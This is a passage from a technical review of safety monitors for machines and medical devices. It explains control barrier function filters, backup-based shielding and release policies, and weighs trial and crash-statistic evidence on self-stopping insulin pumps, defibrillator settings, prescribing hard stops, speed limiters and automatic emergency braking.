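A theorem by Nagumo states that a set like this is forward invariant if and only if h never decreases at the boundary. A monitor that applied this rule alone would do nothing until the last instant and then correct abruptly. Earlier researchers had gone to the other extreme and forbidden h to decrease anywhere, which would stop a car from approaching an obstacle at all. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use a condition between the two:

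dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as a positive constant times h. The condition allows h to fall quickly far inside the safe set, only slowly near the boundary, and not at all at the boundary.

The filter applies to systems whose state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes what happens without a command and g describes the command's effect. At each moment, it solves this problem:

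- Choose the command u that minimises ‖u − u_des‖², where u_des is the command the primary controller wants.
- Subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)), with u within the limits of the machinery.

The left side of the inequality is the rate at which h would change under the command u. This type of problem is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. Ames and colleagues report that controllers of the same form had already run 200 to 1,000 times a second on walking robots and scale-model cars.

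In the wall example with α(h) = h, the inequality becomes u ≤ h/(2x2) − 1. For a vehicle 2 units from the wall whose driver wants full acceleration, the filter gives these results:

| Speed | h | Command after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.75 | Full acceleration (1), unchanged |
| 1.0 | 3.00 | Half acceleration (0.5) |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | Moderate braking (−0.42) |
| 2.0 | 0 | Full braking (−1) |

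A Simplex monitor with frequent checks would allow full acceleration in the first three rows and brake fully in the last. The filter intervenes earlier and more gently. Designers can change how early and how strongly it intervenes by choosing a different α. With α(h) = 5h, the filter would not change the command at a speed of 1.5 and would brake harder later.

The Robotarium, a laboratory that lets people run their own code on its small robots over the internet, uses such a filter to prevent collisions. Checking every submitted program would take its staff too long, and the filter changes each experiment as little as possible.

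Researchers disagree about how smooth these filters are in practice. Hobbs and colleagues say the filters avoid chattering, the rapid switching seen in a Simplex design. Jäger and colleagues list chattering among the filters' main faults, because small fluctuations near the boundary can repeatedly turn the constraint on and off. Ames and colleagues prove that the command varies smoothly with the state under certain conditions, but it can still change steeply. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) reports that very strong protection against measurement error makes the command swing drastically when the state changes slightly. Smoothness therefore depends on the tuning and on how noisy the sensors are.

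A filter can also keep a system safe without letting it finish its task. For example, a robot that stops forever in front of an obstacle satisfies its safety constraint but never reaches its destination. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses filtered systems that come to rest in the wrong place, circle endlessly or drift away without limit.

### Calculating the safe set in advance or simulating the backup

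Engineers can calculate a safe set before the system runs, as in the wall example, so that the monitor only has to evaluate a formula. However, the calculation becomes intractable for systems with many variables, and the approximations engineers use instead can leave out much of the true safe set.

The alternative is to simulate the backup manoeuvre while the system runs, as the F-16's ground-avoidance system does. The monitor forecasts the path the system would follow if the backup controller took over. It checks that this path stays within the constraints and ends in a backup set, a small set of known safe states. If both hold, one short simulation shows that the system can remain safe indefinitely.

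Simulation works better in changing surroundings, because the monitor can use the latest map or obstacle positions. But forecasts become less accurate further into the future. A computer also checks only selected moments along the path, so it needs an extra margin to rule out a violation between them. If the monitor cannot find a new safe path, it can follow the last one it verified. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the backup controller can be an unverified program, because the monitor checks each path before relying on it.

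Monitors that simulate a backup can still intervene needlessly. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods in two simulated scenarios. In one, a robot must get down a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through it. The robot's backup manoeuvre is to hide in a pocket at the side. In the other, a car drives along a clear motorway lane, and its backup is to cross a lane containing another vehicle to reach an empty one.

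| Method | What it checks | Share of time the primary controller's command was unchanged: hallway | Motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | Whether the backup manoeuvre stays safe as the state changes | 28.8% | 60.8% |
| Model Predictive Shielding | Whether the backup would be safe after one more step of the primary controller | 55.3% | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | Whether the backup would be safe after any of many longer periods | 87.5% | 100% |

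Only gatekeeper got the robot to the end of the hallway. With the other two methods, the robot kept retreating to the pocket. On the motorway, these methods made the car change lanes although its own lane was clear. These were false interventions, since the primary controller could safely have carried on. They happened because both methods tested whether the backup manoeuvre was possible soon.

Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the command unchanged wherever Model Predictive Shielding does, provided gatekeeper looks at least one step ahead. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the figures are averages of five simulated runs per scenario and one author helped to develop gatekeeper.

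The method also relies on the primary controller, which is a problem when nobody trusts that controller. It can accept a state from which the backup would fail now but work a few seconds later. Until then, safety depends on the primary controller doing what the simulation predicted. That may be reasonable if the controller is a program the monitor can run in advance, but a monitor cannot simulate a human driver's next ten seconds in the same way.

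### Handing control back

Suppose a driver keeps the accelerator pressed while heading for a wall. An unlatched Simplex monitor returns control as soon as the danger clears. It brakes until the car is slow enough for one more step of acceleration, lets the driver accelerate, then brakes again, so the car approaches the wall in a series of jerks. A latched monitor could brake the car to a standstill and hold it there until the driver resets the monitor.

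The same proof covers a monitor that releases control early and one that keeps it until the car stops, as long as the monitor repeats its check before it returns control. The choice matters more when the monitor intervenes wrongly. If it wrongly brakes a car travelling at 20 m/s and releases it after 0.3 seconds, the car loses 2.4 m/s. If it keeps braking until the car stops, the car is stationary in moving traffic after 2.5 seconds.

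A release condition can fall between these extremes. For example, the F-16's system holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground. Leaving the decision to a human is useful when someone needs to find out what went wrong before restarting.

### The theorem and what it assumes

The main theorem about control barrier functions has four conditions:

- The system starts in the safe set, so h ≥ 0.
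- Its state changes exactly as the model f(x) + g(x)u describes.
- In every state in the safe set, some available command satisfies dh/dt ≥ −α(h).
- The filter always applies such a command, and the command does not change abruptly as the state changes.

If all four hold, the system never leaves the safe set. The reason is that h would have to pass through zero on its way to becoming negative, and at zero the condition does not let it decrease. If α(h) is γh for some positive constant γ, h can never fall faster than exponential decay:

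h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt)

The right-hand side approaches zero but never becomes negative.

Applying the theorem to a real machine means assuming that the machine has enough control authority, that the model and the sensors are correct, and that the constraint accurately describes the hazard.

Control authority, which means that some available command always satisfies the condition, is the easiest of these to settle in advance. A badly chosen h can lack it. If the designer of the wall example had used only the distance to the wall, h = −x1, its rate of change would be −x2, which does not include acceleration, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. Ames and colleagues handle such cases when commands can be as strong as necessary, but in 2016 they left the case of limited commands open.

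If a filter simulates a backup manoeuvre, it has a solution whenever the manoeuvre works, because the backup command is itself a solution. Without a backup, constraints and limits on the machinery can conflict and leave the filter with no solution. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, give tests that show in advance where this can happen, though only for systems with linear equations. When constraints conflict, designers have to decide which takes priority. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft design that deals with the most urgent danger first, so the aircraft might leave its permitted airspace to avoid hitting the ground.

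The command must also arrive on time. In *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, de Niza, Andersson and Moreno flew a small drone that a monitor kept inside a virtual fence. The monitor checked each command with a general-purpose logic solver, and they could not guarantee how long the solver would take. They therefore added a second piece of verified code that ran just before each deadline and commanded the drone to hover if the solver had not finished. In tests, the solver sometimes took too long, and this code kept the drone inside the fence.

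The model is never exact, but engineers can often put a limit on its error. Suppose a monitor is designed for a car that brakes at 8 m/s², and it starts braking from 20 m/s when the car is 25 metres from an obstacle. If the road is wet and the car brakes at only 6 m/s², it hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves that, under certain conditions, a disturbed system stays within a relaxed version of the safe set, so designers can place the boundary some distance short of the real danger. They can also require a command to be safe for every disturbance up to a stated size. In the example, this means braking from about 33 metres even on dry roads, unless the monitor can detect that the road is dry.

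A proof can also succeed because of an error in the model. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) describes modelling flaws that let a proof tool certify a faulty controller. For example, if a model assumed that obstacles never appear closer than the stopping distance, the proof would be correct but would not apply if a child ran into the road closer than that.

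Correct sensing is harder to guarantee. In *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026) write that in real applications "the state will never be perfectly known". Their filter surrounds the estimated path with an envelope that contains the true path, and they prove that some available command always keeps the whole envelope safe. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) similarly requires the command to be safe for every state that could have produced the estimate. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) combined this approach with backup manoeuvres and tested the combination on a Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera.

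All of these guarantees require a known limit on the sensing error. Engineers can often measure this limit for a wheel-speed sensor or a position receiver. Finding one is much harder for a camera and neural network, which might miss a pedestrian entirely rather than misjudge their position by a few metres. The monitor would then calculate a large positive h, as if the road were empty, and let the car continue.

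The assumption that the constraint captures the hazard is at least as hard to meet, and no calculation inside the model can test it. Even a correct proof that the protection system at Moerdijk would keep liquid out of the flare would not have covered the pressure in the reactor. A car that always stops before the obstacle ahead satisfies h ≥ 0 even if the lorry behind hits it. Designers could add a constraint for the lorry, but they would have to think of it first, and the car might then have no command that satisfies both constraints.

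## Controlled trials of devices that warn, block or act

Researchers randomly assign people to groups so that the groups are otherwise alike, give each group a different monitor, and compare what happens. They use these trials because no model of a sleeping patient or a hurried doctor is accurate enough for a mathematical proof that a monitor works.

In a fair comparison of warning with acting, both groups have the same sensor and alarm, but only one group's device also acts. Trials of insulin pumps come closest to this. Trials of implanted defibrillators show what happens when a monitor acts too readily, and a trial of prescribing software shows what happens when a monitor blocks a correct command.

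### Insulin pumps that stop themselves

People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin to lower their blood glucose. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can lead to confusion, seizures and loss of consciousness. Many patients therefore use a pump with a glucose sensor that sounds an alarm when glucose falls too low.

When a low-glucose alarm sounds at night, the patient is asleep and, according to *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*, may already be unconscious. Some pumps therefore stop delivering insulin for up to two hours if the patient does not respond. Stopping delivery cannot supply glucose or remove the insulin already in the body.

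In a trial called ASPIRE In-Home, Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013, *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*) tested an insulin pump that stopped when its glucose sensor read 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) or less. They randomly assigned 247 people aged 16 to 70 who had at least two night-time episodes of low glucose during a run-in period, usually two weeks long. For three months, 121 people used this pump and 126 used a pump with the same type of sensor but no automatic stop.

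| Outcome | Pump that stops itself | Pump without automatic stop |
|---|---|---|
| Night-time low-glucose episodes per person per week | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Average severity of a night-time episode (mg/dL × minutes) | 980 | 1,568 |
| Share of night-time readings below 70 mg/dL | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| People with a severe episode | 0 | 4 |

The severity score combines how far glucose fell with how long it stayed low. It was 37.5 per cent lower with the automatic stop, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (P < 0.001).

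The researchers also checked whether the stops raised glucose over the longer term by measuring glycated haemoglobin, which reflects average glucose over the previous few months. The groups' changes differed by 0.05 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.15). They had decided in advance that any difference below 0.4 was acceptable.

The evidence on severe episodes, those that caused seizures or coma or required medical help, is much weaker. All four people who had one were in the group without the automatic stop, but that would happen by chance about one time in 15 if the two pumps were equally safe. For one of the four, the sensor never read below 76 mg/dL, so a pump set to stop at 70 would not have stopped either.

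The trial's definition of an episode also favoured the automatic stop. The researchers left out episodes in which the patient used the pump's controls, for example to change the insulin dose, which excluded many cases in which an alarm might have worked. The share of readings below 70 mg/dL, which this exclusion did not affect, also fell substantially. However, those readings came from the same sensor that triggered the stops, and its average error was 13.6 per cent, or about 10 mg/dL at the threshold. Patients and doctors knew which pump each patient had. Medtronic, the manufacturer, paid for the trial and took part in the analysis.

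### What an unnecessary stop costs

The pumps in ASPIRE stopped about twice a day per person. More than half of these stops lasted less than five minutes, probably because the patient was awake and restarted the pump. At night, one stop in five lasted the full two hours.

At the end of these long night-time stops, a third of the glucose readings were still below 70 mg/dL, which shows the limits of just stopping insulin. Two hours after the insulin resumed, only 4 per cent were below 70, but 26 per cent were above 200, well above normal. The researchers did not know whether patients had eaten in the meantime, so they could not tell how much of this rise the stop had caused.

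The main danger of too little insulin is ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood that can kill. Nobody in either group developed it. Three people with the self-stopping pump and none in the other group had severe high glucose, which the researchers attributed to faults in the tubing that delivers the insulin.

Stopping insulin unnecessarily therefore usually raises glucose for a few hours, and an awake patient can cancel the stop. A missed episode of low glucose can end in a seizure. This difference is a strong reason to let the pump act on an imperfect sensor, provided the pump restarts by itself.

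### Stopping before glucose is low

A pump that stops only after a low reading can shorten an episode but will often be too late to prevent it. Newer pumps, like the train monitor, use a forecast to stop earlier.

*The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia* describes when one Medtronic pump stops delivering insulin. The user sets a low glucose limit. The pump stops when glucose is less than 70 mg/dL above this limit and is predicted to be within about 20 mg/dL of it in 30 minutes. With a limit of 60 mg/dL, a reading of 110 that is falling by 1.5 mg/dL a minute gives a forecast of 65, so the pump stops. If the reading is falling by only 0.5 mg/dL a minute, the forecast is 95 and the pump keeps running.

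The PROLOG trial tested a predictive pump from another company, Tandem. The 103 participants, aged 6 to 72, used it for three weeks and a pump without automatic stops for another three, in random order. The median share of time below 70 mg/dL was 2.6 per cent with the predictive pump and 3.2 per cent without it. The estimated difference was 0.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.5 to 1.1), or about 12 minutes a day. Medicine Matters' *Predictive insulin-suspend algorithm cuts hypoglycemia without consequent hyperglycemia* (2018) reports averages instead, 3.1 per cent with the predictive pump and 4.5 per cent without it. The gap between the averages is larger, about 20 minutes a day, probably because averages give more weight to people who have a lot of hypoglycaemia.

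A six-month trial of Medtronic's predictive insulin pump in 154 children and adolescents used a stricter glucose threshold of 63 mg/dL. Participants spent 1.5 per cent of their time below it with the predictive function and 2.6 per cent without it.

Other trials test too many features at once to isolate the effect of any one. Medtronic's *New Study Demonstrates Safety and Effectiveness of the MiniMed TM 640G System* (2019) reports on SMILE, a trial in adults prone to severe hypoglycaemia. The control group used pumps without continuous glucose sensors, so any benefit could have come from the sensor's readings and alarms as well as from automatically stopping insulin.

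Jacobsen, Sherr and colleagues (2023), in *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, found 11 studies of pumps that stop automatically, ten of them randomised. The studies had 1,130 participants in total, and the longest lasted a year.

### Defibrillators that wait longer before acting

An implanted defibrillator monitors the heartbeat and treats dangerously fast rhythms that start in the heart's lower chambers. It can interrupt the rhythm with a short burst of rapid pacing or an electric shock. A warning would be of little use because the patient may faint within seconds.

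The device can also intervene when there is no emergency, because exercise and less dangerous rhythms from the heart's upper chambers raise the heart rate too. Doctors can reduce these false interventions by raising the heart rate at which the device acts, or by setting it to act only if the fast rhythm continues.

The MADIT-RIT trial, led by Arthur Moss and published in 2012, tested both approaches. It randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three groups. All of them had received a defibrillator as a precaution and had no history of the dangerous rhythms it treats. The table shows how long a fast rhythm had to last before the device began treatment:

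| Heart rate (beats per minute) | Conventional setting | High-rate setting | Delayed setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170–199 | 2.5 seconds | No treatment | 60 seconds |
| 200–249 | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 250 or more | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

Suppose a patient's heart beats at 185 beats per minute for 20 seconds and then slows down by itself. With the conventional setting, the device starts treatment after 2.5 seconds, but with either of the new settings it doesn't treat the patient. At 260 beats per minute, which is much more dangerous, the device waits only 1.5 seconds longer with the new settings than with the conventional one.

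Over an average of 1.4 years, the groups had these results:

| Outcome | Conventional (514 patients) | High-rate (500) | Delayed (486) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received treatment for the wrong rhythm | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Received treatment for the right rhythm | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Died | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

The high-rate setting reduced the risk of a first wrong treatment by 79 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 66 to 87), and the delayed setting reduced it by 76 per cent (60 to 85). Fainting was not significantly more common with either setting.

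Treatment for correctly identified rhythms also became much rarer. Deaths did not rise, so the devices were probably not missing emergencies. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) suggests that many of the slower rhythms end without treatment. A conventional device that treated one of these had identified it correctly but intervened when no harm was imminent. Counting only misidentified rhythms therefore understates the number of false interventions.

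The fall in deaths is less certain, because only 71 patients died in the trial. The high-rate setting reduced the risk of death by an estimated 55 per cent, with a confidence interval from 15 to 76 per cent. The delayed setting reduced it by an estimated 44 per cent, with an interval from a 70 per cent reduction to a 2 per cent increase.

It is also unclear why fewer patients died. The American College of Cardiology says that unnecessary pacing, as well as unnecessary shocks, may be harmful, but treats the finding on deaths as a hypothesis for further study. Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues re-examined the trial's data in *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT* because the cause was still not fully understood.

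Stuart's *AHA*, a report from the American Heart Association's meeting, quotes the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff, whose advice to doctors is "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy". He accepts that devices will then miss some important rhythms. The F-16 developers set similar priorities because pilots could switch the system off. A heart patient cannot easily switch off a device, but a false intervention acts directly on the heart.

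The delay in MADIT-RIT was long for rhythms that often stop by themselves and short for those that can quickly kill, so the trial does not show that waiting is always better. A train heading for an occupied section of track is more like the quickly fatal rhythms, because the danger will seldom go away if the monitor waits.

### A block on a dangerous pair of drugs

Hospital software warns doctors when they prescribe drugs that interact badly, but doctors see so many warnings that they often dismiss them. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested whether blocking the prescription would work better when doctors combined warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Taking both greatly increases the risk of bleeding.

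Penn Medicine, the university's health system, distinguishes between a soft stop, which only displays an alert, and a hard stop, which blocks the order. Strom's team used a "nearly hard stop", which doctors could bypass only by a deliberately inconvenient route. According to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, they had to call the pharmacy.

The trial ran at two hospitals in Philadelphia from August 2006 to February 2007. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the block or to the hospitals' usual procedure, in which a pharmacist followed up. They counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

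| | Near-hard stop | Usual procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Desired responses | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Patients with a reported treatment delay | 4 | 0 |

The odds that a clinician would reorder the drug were about an eighth as high with the block as without it (adjusted odds ratio 0.12, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33). But four patients who needed treatment immediately had to wait for it, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months because of these delays. The board had at first refused to approve the trial because the block seemed so certain to help that withholding it from half the clinicians would be unethical.

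According to Penn Medicine, the delays did not injure anyone, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the block "actually hurt people". The researchers called the delays clinically important, so the patients were put at risk even if none suffered lasting harm.

The trial's main measure could not distinguish a good block from a bad one. If a patient needed the antibiotic and the doctor gave up on ordering it after the alert, the researchers would have counted that as a desired response. They also did not show how many cases of bleeding the block prevented, so readers cannot weigh those cases against the four delays.

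The block enforced the rule that no patient should take both drugs, which was too strict. About 300 patients a year at the hospitals still receive the combination, sometimes for good reasons, such as treating people with HIV. A blocked prescription stays blocked until a clinician acts, whereas an insulin pump restarts within two hours even if nobody responds. The hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call the doctor, who can then explain why a patient needs both drugs.

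Other hard stops have done better. In a later review by Powers and colleagues, reported by TechTarget, the delivery of care improved in 11 of the 15 studies that measured it. Patients' health improved in half of the studies that measured it, with improvements including fewer blood clots in trauma patients and fewer allergic reactions to drugs. Only four studies compared hard stops directly with soft ones, and hard stops did better in three of them.

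Warnings can also work. Bell, Khimji and colleagues reviewed 69 studies in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) and found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of them. In one randomised trial, alerts about drug interactions reduced dangerous combinations and shortened stays in intensive care.

The overall figure is probably too favourable. Alerts improved prescribing in 50 of the 56 non-randomised studies but in only 8 of the 13 randomised trials. Many of the non-randomised studies compared prescribing before and after a hospital introduced an alert, and prescribing may have changed for other reasons. Only 11 of the 69 studies reported what happened to patients, and 7 of those found a benefit.

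### Speed limiters that drivers can override

Intelligent speed assistance compares a car's speed with the local limit. An advisory version displays or sounds a warning. An intervening version restricts the engine or makes the accelerator harder to press, and usually lets the driver override it.

In a British project led by the University of Leeds, 79 people drove cars with a speed limiter they could override. The limiter was off for the first month, on for the next four and off again for the last. It reduced speeding, but the effect largely disappeared when the researchers switched it off. The drivers most inclined to speed overrode it most often. The researchers projected, from changes in speed rather than crash counts, that a limiter drivers could not override would prevent far more injuries than an advisory one.

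New York City began fitting speed limiters to its own vehicles in 2022. Drivers can override them for 15 seconds at a time by pressing a button. An evaluation by the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center found that the time vehicles spent more than 11 miles per hour over the speed limit fell by about 64 per cent. Because the city tracks its vehicles, its employees have more reason to comply than private drivers, for whom the effect could be smaller.

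The European Union has required speed assistance in all new cars since July 2024. Manufacturers can choose a warning, a pedal that pushes back or automatic speed control, and drivers can override the system or turn it off. Both warning and intervening versions are therefore in ordinary use. But buyers choose their own cars, so a simple comparison would mix the effect of the device with differences between drivers.

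An override lets a driver speed up to escape danger, but it also lets a determined speeder ignore the limit. A limiter without an override would prevent more speeding but, like the prescribing block, could stop someone with a good reason to go ahead.

### Other users, later habits and rare disasters

Trial participants often differ from the people who will eventually use a device. ASPIRE required people to wear their sensors at least 80 per cent of the time during the run-in, so it left out those who found the sensors hard to tolerate. It also excluded anyone with more than one severe episode in the previous six months, although such people might benefit most. The patients in MADIT-RIT had no history of dangerous rhythms, and a longer delay could be riskier for someone who has already survived one.

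People may also change their habits once they trust a device. A patient might eat less carefully before bed because the pump will stop insulin by itself, or a driver might pay less attention to speed signs. In ASPIRE, patients in both groups used similar amounts of insulin and checked their blood sugar about equally often, but three months may be too short for new habits to develop.

Rare harms are the hardest to measure. In ASPIRE, patients used the self-stopping pumps for about 30 patient-years without a case of ketoacidosis. That result is still statistically compatible with a true rate of one case every ten patient-years, which would be alarmingly high.

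The group without the automatic stop had 0.13 episodes of severe hypoglycaemia per patient-year. A trial would need about 670 patient-years to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate, and ASPIRE had 62. By the same calculation, detecting a halving in the rate of a disaster that occurs once in a million operating hours would take almost 90 million hours of operation, which only records of everyday use can supply.

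## Crash statistics for cars that warn or brake by themselves

The most widely studied car monitor is automatic emergency braking, which warns the driver of a collision ahead and brakes if the driver does not. Police in the United States record millions of crashes a year, enough to reveal effects that no trial could measure. But nobody assigned cars with this system to drivers at random, so researchers have to separate the monitor's effect from other differences between the cars and between their drivers.

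### How a car decides to warn and then brake

The monitor uses a camera, radar or both to measure the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast the gap is closing. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time to collision, which is the time left if neither vehicle changes speed. As this time gets shorter, the car first gives a forward collision warning. If the driver brakes too gently, the car adds braking force. If the driver does nothing, it brakes by itself.

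In one test used in US safety ratings, a car travelling at 45 miles per hour comes up behind another travelling at 20. The gap closes at 25 miles per hour, or 11.2 metres per second. If the rear car can brake at 8 m/s², it has to start braking by the time the gap is about 8 metres, 0.7 seconds before it would otherwise hit the car in front. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs a warning at about 25 metres, 2.2 seconds before impact.

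The driver might be planning to steer around the vehicle ahead instead. Suppose this means moving 2 metres sideways at an acceleration of 5 m/s². That takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed, whereas the time needed to stop grows with speed:

| Speed towards a stationary car | Last point for full braking | Last point for steering |
|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h | 6 metres | 9 metres |
| 80 km/h | 31 metres | 20 metres |
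| 100 km/h | 48 metres | 25 metres |

At 36 km/h, the monitor can wait to brake until it is too late to swerve, so it will seldom brake for a driver who was about to do so. At 100 km/h, it has to brake while the driver still has 23 metres to start swerving. If it waited until it was too late to swerve, it would hit the stationary car at about 70 km/h. Designers of a high-speed system must therefore accept either more false interventions or more severe collisions.

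### Quasi-induced exposure

The largest studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers pool data with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). MITRE, a non-profit, analyses the data.

Police reports do not show how far each car travels in a year, so researchers cannot use them to calculate crashes per mile. PARTS instead uses quasi-induced exposure, a method that measures the amount of driving indirectly by counting control crashes, which must be of a type that the monitor does not affect. For automatic braking, PARTS compares crashes in which the car hits the vehicle ahead with control crashes in which another vehicle hits the car from behind.

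Suppose that cars with automatic braking have 100 striking crashes for every 400 control crashes, and cars without it have 200 for every 400. Dividing the first ratio, 0.25, by the second, 0.5, gives an odds ratio of 0.5, or a 50 per cent reduction in striking crashes. If the equipped cars had travelled twice as far, they would have had about 200 striking crashes and 800 control crashes, and the odds ratio would be the same.

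PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) applies this method to 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 states. It gives these counts:

| | Hit the vehicle ahead | Hit from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With automatic braking | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.32 |
| Without it | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.76 |

These counts alone imply a reduction of 58 per cent. But cars with automatic braking are newer on average and differ in other ways, so PARTS adjusted for factors such as the driver's age and sex, the weather, the speed limit, and the vehicle's type and model year. The adjusted estimate was 49 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 48 to 50.

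The adjustment made much more difference for the study's other monitors. Some cars also brake for pedestrians. Others have lane departure warning, which alerts a driver who is drifting out of the lane. Some of those also have lane keeping, which briefly steers the car back, or lane centring, which steers continuously. PARTS compared the lane systems using crashes in which a single vehicle left the road.

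| Monitor | Reduction from the raw counts | Reduction after adjustment (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking for vehicles | 58% | 49% (48 to 50) |
| Automatic braking for pedestrians | 26% | 9% (3 to 14) |
| Lane departure warning only | 8% | 2% (−1 to 5) |
| Warning and lane keeping | 32% | 5% (3 to 8) |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | 40% | 4% (1 to 8) |

The confidence intervals account for chance but not for errors in the adjustment. An error of five percentage points would hardly matter for automatic braking, but it could eliminate the estimated effect of lane keeping.

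The control crashes correct for how much people drive but only partly for how they drive, so differences between buyers could cause errors. A cautious driver who leaves a long gap will hit fewer vehicles but may be hit from behind about as often as anyone else. If cautious people were more likely to buy cars with automatic braking, the method would attribute some of the crashes they avoided through caution to the monitor. Age, sex and type of vehicle account for only part of this difference.

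The estimated effect rose from 46 per cent for model years 2015 to 2017 to 52 per cent for 2021 to 2023, as automatic braking spread from a minority of new cars to nearly all of them. This suggests that cautious buyers are not the main explanation for the effect. However, so few recent cars lack automatic braking that PARTS had to estimate how recent cars would have performed without it, by assuming that the 2015 to 2019 trend among unequipped cars had continued. If other improvements made new cars safer faster than that trend implies, the 52 per cent estimate is too high.

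### Injuries, pedestrians and difficult conditions

A second study of the same vehicles, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), breaks the results down by the worst injury in each crash:

| Worst injury | Reduction in front-to-rear crashes | Reduction in frontal crashes with pedestrians and cyclists |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes studied | 49.1% (48.5 to 49.7) | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2) |
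| Moderate or worse | 55.3% (53.8 to 56.8) | 7.9% (2.1 to 13.3) |
| Serious or fatal | 41.8% (36.2 to 46.9) | 10.0% (1.5 to 17.8) |

For pedestrians and cyclists, the first row includes only crashes with a reported or possible injury, because people often do not report the others.

Automatic braking reduces moderate injuries more than it reduces crashes, probably because it makes some of the remaining collisions less severe. A car that brakes late may still hit the vehicle ahead, but too slowly to hurt anyone. That crash counts in the first row but not the second. PARTS could not tell how much of the reduction in injuries came from preventing crashes and how much from making them less severe.

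The effect is smaller for serious and fatal crashes. PARTS suggests that many of these involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems do not handle well. There were too few fatal crashes for a reliable separate estimate.

For pedestrians and cyclists, the three intervals overlap so much that they provide no evidence that the effect depends on injury severity. The effect is also much smaller than for vehicles. The monitor has far less time to react to someone who steps out from behind a parked car than to a vehicle that has been in view for several seconds, and pedestrians in dark clothing are hard to detect at night.

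An earlier study, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2022), covers 93 models and 13 states and compares automatic braking in different conditions. Automatic braking reduced front-to-rear crashes by 50 per cent on straight roads but by 34 per cent on curves, where the sensors may stop detecting the vehicle ahead or place it in the wrong lane. The reduction was 50 per cent in daylight and 42 per cent in the dark. For drivers aged 75 and over, it was 34 per cent. In the 2025 data, the systems also worked less well in heavier vehicles and when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, bus or lorry.

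PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) looks for weak points in another way, by identifying where cars with automatic braking make up an unusually large share of the cars in front-to-rear crashes. They were overrepresented on curves, on wintry roads and among older drivers, which fits the earlier results for curves and older drivers. But a large share does not by itself show that the monitor failed. Older drivers, for example, might be more likely to own cars with automatic braking. PARTS presents the results as leads for further research.

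### Warning compared with acting

The 2022 study also included cars that could only warn of a collision ahead. PARTS compared them, and cars that could both warn and brake, with cars that had neither function:

| Front-to-rear crashes | Warning only | Warning and automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16% fewer (13 to 20) | 49% fewer (48 to 50) |
| With any injury | 19% fewer (13 to 25) | 53% fewer (51 to 54) |
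| With a serious or fatal injury | 21% fewer (−7 to 41) | 42% fewer (33 to 50) |

Out of every 100 crashes among cars with neither function, 84 would still happen if the cars had a warning, and 51 if they also had automatic braking. Adding automatic braking therefore prevented about 39 per cent of the crashes that remained after a warning. This is what we would expect from the stopping-distance calculation.

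The comparison is less controlled than the insulin pump trial, in which both groups had the same type of sensor. Cars that only warned may have had worse sensors than cars that also braked, and carmakers set their own thresholds. PARTS adjusted for car model, but not for differences between versions of the equipment.

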